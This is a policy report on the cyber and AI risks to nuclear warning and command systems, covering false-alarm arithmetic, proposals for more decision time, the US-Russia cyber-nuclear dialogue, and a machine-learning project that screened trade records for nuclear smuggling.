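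A calculation with invented numbers, which are not estimates of the real risk, helps show what better software could and could not do. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Over ten million days, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

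| Invented case, over ten million days | Attacks detected | Accidental false alarms | Spoofed alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 99 | 10,000 | 0 | about 1% |
| Tenfold cut in false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 0 | about 9% |
| Same cut, with a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of successful spoofing | 99 | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 1% |

Machine learning that cut accidental false alarms tenfold would be a large improvement, but the whole gain would disappear if it also let an enemy spoof the system once every 1,000 days. Even one successful spoof every 10,000 days would cut the share of alarms that are real from 9% to about 5%. Stoutland's hope for better radar therefore has to be weighed against his fear of deception, and tests need to measure vulnerability to spoofing as well as accidental errors.

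The result also depends heavily on the prior chance of an attack. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, about half of the original system's alarms would be real, and officers would be right to take an alarm more seriously. The calculation treats the warning system as a single unit and leaves out the cross-checks between satellites and radars.

### Three recommendations

Dumbacher and Stoutland's first recommendation was that digital security and reliability should count as much as cost, schedule and performance. The administration and Congress should agree on minimum thresholds, and a system that fell short should not join the nuclear forces. The thresholds would cover intrusion, loss of access during a crisis, corrupted or spoofed data, problems in connecting new equipment to old, and whether anyone can explain what the software does. Programmes would have to meet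 them at every stage of development, and independent testers would check each system before it entered service. Dumbacher and Stoutland accepted that this might cause delays, and that some of the old equipment needed replacing urgently. They did not propose any thresholds, which would be especially difficult to set for explainability because it has no agreed measure.

They also wanted tests designed for digital systems in nuclear forces, and wanted the government to seriously consider another approach if a system could not meet the standard. A normal acceptance test checks whether a product does what the contract requires. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had argued that tests of AI should also look for weaknesses outside the expected conditions. The training data also has to resemble the conditions in which the system will work, which is hard to arrange for a nuclear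 attack.

The last recommendation was to review nuclear policy as the technology changed, including, for example, at what point a person should check the software's reading of raw radar data. The specialists interviewed for the report disagreed about the larger consequences, and the report does not take a side. Some suggested getting rid of land-based missiles. Others thought those missiles were worth keeping as insurance because they might be less exposed to cyberattack than submarines and bombers.

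### The case for more AI

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning can point out that the existing systems are far from safe. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from older computers without machine learning. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that autonomous systems, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis.

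*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives more specific examples. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also detect odd patterns in sensor readings and alert operators to a faulty sensor, which might have helped in past false alarms caused by broken equipment. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. None of these uses would take the launch decision away from the president.

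Agahi's main reservation is that detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means. A missile could be a test or the start of a war, and software may not be able to assess the political situation well enough to tell which. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of interpreting warnings, but a weak reason to exclude machine learning from the sensors. The strongest case for AI is as an additional check that can give officers reason to doubt an alarm. If they had time to read only the AI's output, they would have no way to catch its mistakes.

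### Where the programmes stand in 2026

Part of FORGE is now in use. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations on September 23, 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, SciTec won the agreement in 2022 to supply mission data processing, and in early 2025 it took on completing the wider FORGE framework. The acceptance doesn't show how much of the processing uses machine learning, because programmers can also write data-processing rules by hand.

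FORGE's command-and-control system is further behind. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) reports that the Space Force restructured the troubled programme in 2023 and that officials expected command and control to be fully working in 2028. The 2020 report had cited a GAO warning that the ground system might not be ready for the first new satellite. The warning was sound, since the Space Force prepared an interim ground system to avoid delaying the satellites, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

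The satellites were late too. The 2020 report gave 2025 as the launch goal, but by June 2025 the first launch had slipped to March 2026 at the earliest. C4ISRNET (2025) attributed the delay to a crowded launch schedule, while Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) said that programme officials also blamed development problems. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, whose launches began in 1970, while it was still preparing to start fielding the new warning network, according to Albon (2026) in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*. The Pentagon is also developing missile-tracking satellites for low orbit, but GAO (2026) found that the Pentagon was overestimating how ready some critical parts were.

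Strategic Command's plans for AI are less clear. Cortino (2026), in *IST at STRATCOM*, describes how researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology went to the command's deterrence symposium that summer to discuss their work on AI in NC3. This shows that people around the command are discussing the subject, but not what the command intends to buy. The Pentagon's general direction is clearer. Machi (2026), in *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy*, reported that it published a strategy in January 2026 to adopt AI faster and integrate it across all military functions. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

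Some of what Stoutland and Dumbacher wrote about machine learning is now out of date. In 2020 they warned that it could behave unexpectedly outside "a narrow set of conditions", and their examples were mostly programs that classify images or sensor data. AI models can now carry out long and varied tasks, including the network attacks in the AI Security Institute's tests. The 2020 report also discussed machine learning in cybersecurity mainly as a defence, and a version written today would have to give much more space to how attackers use it.

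Counting AI programme by programme is also less informative than it used to be. Isabelle Williams writes in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that AI now interacts across nuclear systems instead of being a separate piece of hardware. It supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that affects how leaders understand a crisis. A budget request for a missile or a satellite would not reveal most of this. Williams also doubts that governments can still assume they can adequately test such technologies, so Stoutland's concern about reliability is less dated than his list of uses.

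The 2020 report's assurance that AI would not go into the NC3 architecture also needs correcting. The report cited Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but the words it quoted were about "nuclear command and control", and the report itself listed planned uses of machine learning in NC3. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over the forces, from the NC3 equipment that supports it. He argues that advanced AI can affect both, and that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", even if nobody ever gives it authority over a weapon.

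## What did Stoutland propose to reduce the risk, and what has come of it?

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer proposed remedies for two problems. A president can never fully trust a warning of attack, and so needs more time to check it. And if two nuclear powers each fear that the other has broken into their computers, they need rules about what is off limits. Governments have since done some of what the 2018 report recommended. Congress has ordered reviews of American NC3, and the United States and China have agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Governments have made much less progress on increasing decision time and on setting rules against hacking nuclear systems.

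NTI developed the recommendations with advice from the study group, so none of them is Stoutland's alone. The authors assumed that the United States would need a reliable deterrent for as long as nuclear weapons were central to its strategy. But they ended by urging governments to ask whether deterrence was becoming obsolete, particularly if confidence in the weapons could not be maintained.

### More time to decide

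The authors argued that no plausible improvement in cybersecurity would let leaders ignore the chance that a warning was fake. More decision time therefore "may be the only way to compensate". One way to get it is to change the missiles' alert status. In 2018, according to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons were ready to launch within minutes. If crews needed hours or days to prepare some of them, nobody could fire those missiles on a single unconfirmed warning.

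The authors did not say how many missiles should come off alert. They asked the military to prepare options that would keep the ability to respond to a real attack, along with ways to confirm or refute warning data. They also wanted the United States to work out mutual steps with other countries, since a false alarm in Moscow could be as dangerous for Americans as one at NORAD.

One argument for keeping missiles ready is that their silos are vulnerable, and an enemy has less to gain from attacking them if the missiles can leave before its warheads arrive. Supporters of prompt launch can also cite Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's own point that digital technology may create new weaknesses in submarines. A government that doubts its submarines has more reason to keep its silo missiles ready. Taking missiles off alert also creates a problem, because putting them back on alert during a crisis could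 look like preparation for an attack.

The strength of these objections depends mostly on the submarines. As long as they can survive and receive orders, the United States can wait and still retaliate, and launching on a false warning looks like the greater risk. If orders might not reach them, a president has more reason to launch early. Longer decision time is therefore much easier to defend if communications are reliable.

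### "Decide under attack"

The study group disagreed about an option called "decide under attack". Under this option, a president who learned of an incoming attack could order a nuclear response that the forces would carry out only after a set delay, such as ten hours. The order might also depend on a condition, such as confirmation of the attack and of who launched it.

Supporters argued that the president could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, and that deterrence would be stronger because the response would follow if the attack was real. Ten hours is far longer than a missile takes to arrive, so by then it would be clear whether there had been an attack. But the delay would not save the missiles in silos, so the response would have to come mainly from submarines and whatever else survived.

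Opponents worried that a president might find it easier to give a delayed order than an immediate one, and that news of the order might leak and prompt another country to attack first. They also doubted that the forces could reliably reverse the order. This is a serious problem in a cyberattack, because the cancellation might have to travel over links the attacker had cut. Requiring confirmation before launch would make a lost message less likely to result in a launch by default.

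Some members were uncomfortable with taking humans out of the loop. An order given in the first minutes could not be matched to the actual scale of the attack, and it would raise legal questions if the president was incapacitated before the forces carried it out.

A president can already wait without giving any order. The scheme adds assurance that retaliation will follow even if the president cannot order it later, and that assurance has to be worth the risk of an order nobody can stop. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer took no side and called for more study. Pedanov's opinion article about the report's presentation in Moscow, *Nuclear Weapons Vulnerable To Cyber Threats*, wrongly described the scheme as their proposal.

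### Resilient systems and people to repair them

Stoutland and his co-authors wanted NC3 to keep working during an attack, so that leaders could reach their forces, each other and foreign governments. They worried most about a single fault disabling several systems at once. They suggested using varied components and suppliers, hardening satellites, testing parts more often and keeping some equipment non-digital.

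They also recommended reducing complexity, which is hard to combine with diversity. Two communication systems from different suppliers are less likely to fail together, but someone has to secure both. The extra work is probably worth it for the few links that carry warnings and launch orders, but it is harder to justify elsewhere.

Because some attacks would still succeed, Stoutland and his co-authors proposed that the government keep a group of experts who understand both cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, including a list of people it could recall quickly. Few people have both skills, and training would start with college courses, so the supply would take years to grow. The proposal also included careful vetting, because an expert with access to these systems could do a lot of damage.

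### Rules against hacking nuclear systems

Even an accidental intrusion could convince a government that someone was about to disable its deterrent. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer therefore proposed norms, or shared expectations about how states behave, against cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems. They admitted that such norms would be difficult to verify, and they called verification of a pledge to leave command and communication systems alone "essentially impossible".

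Dual-use systems make the problem worse, because a state that promises not to attack nuclear systems needs to know which satellites are part of them. The authors suggested that countries could instead separate their conventional and nuclear systems and warn of serious consequences for any attack on the nuclear ones. Separating the systems would take sustained effort, since engineers would have to keep finding and removing unintended connections.

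The authors thought a norm could help even though terrorists and criminals would be less likely to obey it. If states had promised not to attack nuclear systems, a government that suffered such an attack could more readily assume that a non-state group was responsible, and might hold back from retaliating. A state that broke its promise would benefit from the same assumption, but in a crisis, wrongly blaming a non-state group is safer than wrongly blaming Russia.

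The authors wanted the United States to talk with Russia first and to bring in other countries, with China also a priority. They feared that if one country secured its weapons without talking to its rivals, the rivals might see the improvements as a threat.

### The dialogue with Russia

NTI itself held the talks with Russia, starting with conversations in Moscow in 2019 about the 2018 report and then moving online for two years. NTI's *U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue* names the Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies, known as ISKRAN, as co-convener. The talks were "Track II", meaning the participants did not represent their governments.

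NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) lists nine American and British participants and ten Russians. They included Madelyn Creedon, a former senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, and Viktor Esin, a retired colonel general and former chief of staff of Russia's strategic rocket forces. Stoutland took part, signed the foreword with Sam Nunn and Ernest Moniz, and signed the acknowledgments alone. The report has no named author, and participants did not have to agree with all of it, so its six proposals are not Stoutland's personal views.

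The participants proposed that neither country intrude into the other's nuclear weapons, NC3 or warning systems, even to spy, because the other side might mistake spying for preparation for an attack. NTI argued that neither side would lose intelligence that mattered much to its strategic calculations. That is doubtful, because a government that fears a surprise attack badly wants to know what its rival's commanders are doing. The proposal also would not bind third parties, and checking compliance would require new research. But either country could begin with a pledge of its own.

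A more practical proposal would require the officials who can authorise nuclear use to approve any cyber operation that could disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent. In the United States, that means the president. Each government could adopt this rule alone, without inspecting the other. The rule would work only if planners recognised that their target had a nuclear role, which they might miss if it was a dual-use satellite.

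The participants also wanted both governments to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for an attack that severely damaged NC3 or warning systems. The exception may help deter the worst attacks, but it covers the attacks the dialogue was about, and a government might blame the wrong country for one.

Several other proposals were about communication. The two governments would use their cyber hotline within hours of an incident and notify each other of cyber exercises, much as a 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow clarifies military activities at sea. Leaders would also get more secure links, because the existing ones between the two countries' risk-reduction centres would not survive in a nuclear crisis.

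The participants also revived a plan to share data on missile launches. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents had agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, staffed around the clock by both countries, to reduce the danger of a launch on a false warning. It never opened. The governments could not settle questions of tax and liability, and Russia was increasingly worried about American missile defence. Another attempt in 2009 failed. A virtual centre might avoid some of these problems, and China could join it.

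The remaining proposals were to separate nuclear systems from conventional ones where possible, including satellite networks such as GPS, and to keep improving cybersecurity. None of the six involved taking either country's missiles off alert, although this was the most direct option in the 2018 report for gaining decision time.

The talks ended in 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later. When NTI published the proposals in September 2023, Nunn, Moniz and Stoutland conceded that it was "far from a propitious time" for them. NTI now lists the dialogue as a past project. The results it describes are proposals, and it doesn't mention any government adopting them. Official arms control has also weakened. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026, according to Asia Times.

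### Searching trade records for nuclear smuggling

Around the same time, Stoutland was working on a different risk, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In a two-year pilot project, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a nonprofit that analyses security data, tested whether public trade records could reveal companies that secretly buy equipment for nuclear programmes. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes the method and results.

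Analysts started with companies known to have bought goods for a country's nuclear programme, identified their foreign suppliers, then looked for other firms in the same country that bought from those suppliers. C4ADS had used this method on Pakistan in an earlier study. It began with 55 known entities and 36,000 shipments, and found 3,080 new entities of concern. During the research, the US government restricted exports to at least six companies that C4ADS had rated as particularly high risk, adding them to its Entity List.

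The method took a lot of work, partly because trade records spell company names in many ways. The pilot project therefore trained a model to recognise known companies from other details too, such as their addresses and trading partners. The model found up to twice as many of their shipments as ordinary screening and saved about 200 hours of analysts' time. In one test it flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments. Analysts reviewed those 46 in about an hour and found two false positives, as well as several shipments that manual screening had missed.

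This model was poor at finding new companies, so the team looked for them with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. The engineers trained it on trade records that excluded companies with reported links to weapons programmes, so it learned to rebuild ordinary shipments accurately. A large error on a new shipment meant the shipment was unusual in some way, and analysts could investigate it. The autoencoder produced the project's 50 new leads, and the US government listed at least four of the companies during the project.

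One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a research laboratory and enrichment facility linked to a nuclear weapons programme. It had bought lathes, valves and heat exchangers, but analysts could find no trace of it online or in company registries. The older method would have missed the company because it had no recorded trade with known companies. The records did not describe the goods in enough detail to show whether they needed export licences.

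Arterburn and colleagues say the government listed "at least ten" of the companies, while NTI's *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data* says "as many as ten". The total appears to combine the six from the Pakistan study with the four from the autoencoder. The listings are good evidence that the leads were worth investigating, but they don't show how accurate the model is, because the other leads could include innocent and guilty firms. Smugglers could also change their habits, and governments could stop publishing the records.

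This was a much safer use of machine learning than the early-warning software Stoutland worried about. A false lead wastes some of an analyst's time, and a person can check it before anyone acts.

### What governments have done

Congress acted on the cyber threat to NC3 before the 2018 report came out. The defence act for fiscal year 2018, which became law in December 2017, required the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to jointly assess the system's cyber resilience every year. It also required the defence secretary to plan a programme to protect the most important military systems, including the nuclear deterrent. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer welcomed these measures but still wanted changes in nuclear policy.

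NTI has a better claim to have influenced a later law. It had campaigned for a "fail-safe" review of US nuclear weapons, command and warning systems, and Nunn and Moniz made the case in the *Washington Post* in November 2021. The defence act for fiscal year 2022 required such a review. In the foreword they signed together, Stoutland, Nunn and Moniz mention both the campaign and the law, but do not say that the campaign led to the law. NTI now wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out new reviews that take AI into account.

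Talks with China have moved further than those with Russia, though mostly on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Nover reported in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The work on crisis communications matches the 2018 recommendations more closely, because a reliable line between militaries could help clear up a false alarm.

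Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then refers only to "major" military actions. The narrower version could leave AI free to make many smaller decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

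These pledges would rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they would not prevent the false-warning scenario of 2018, in which a human decides based on bad information. Neither the reviews in the two defence acts nor the agreements with China require the United States to take any missiles off alert.
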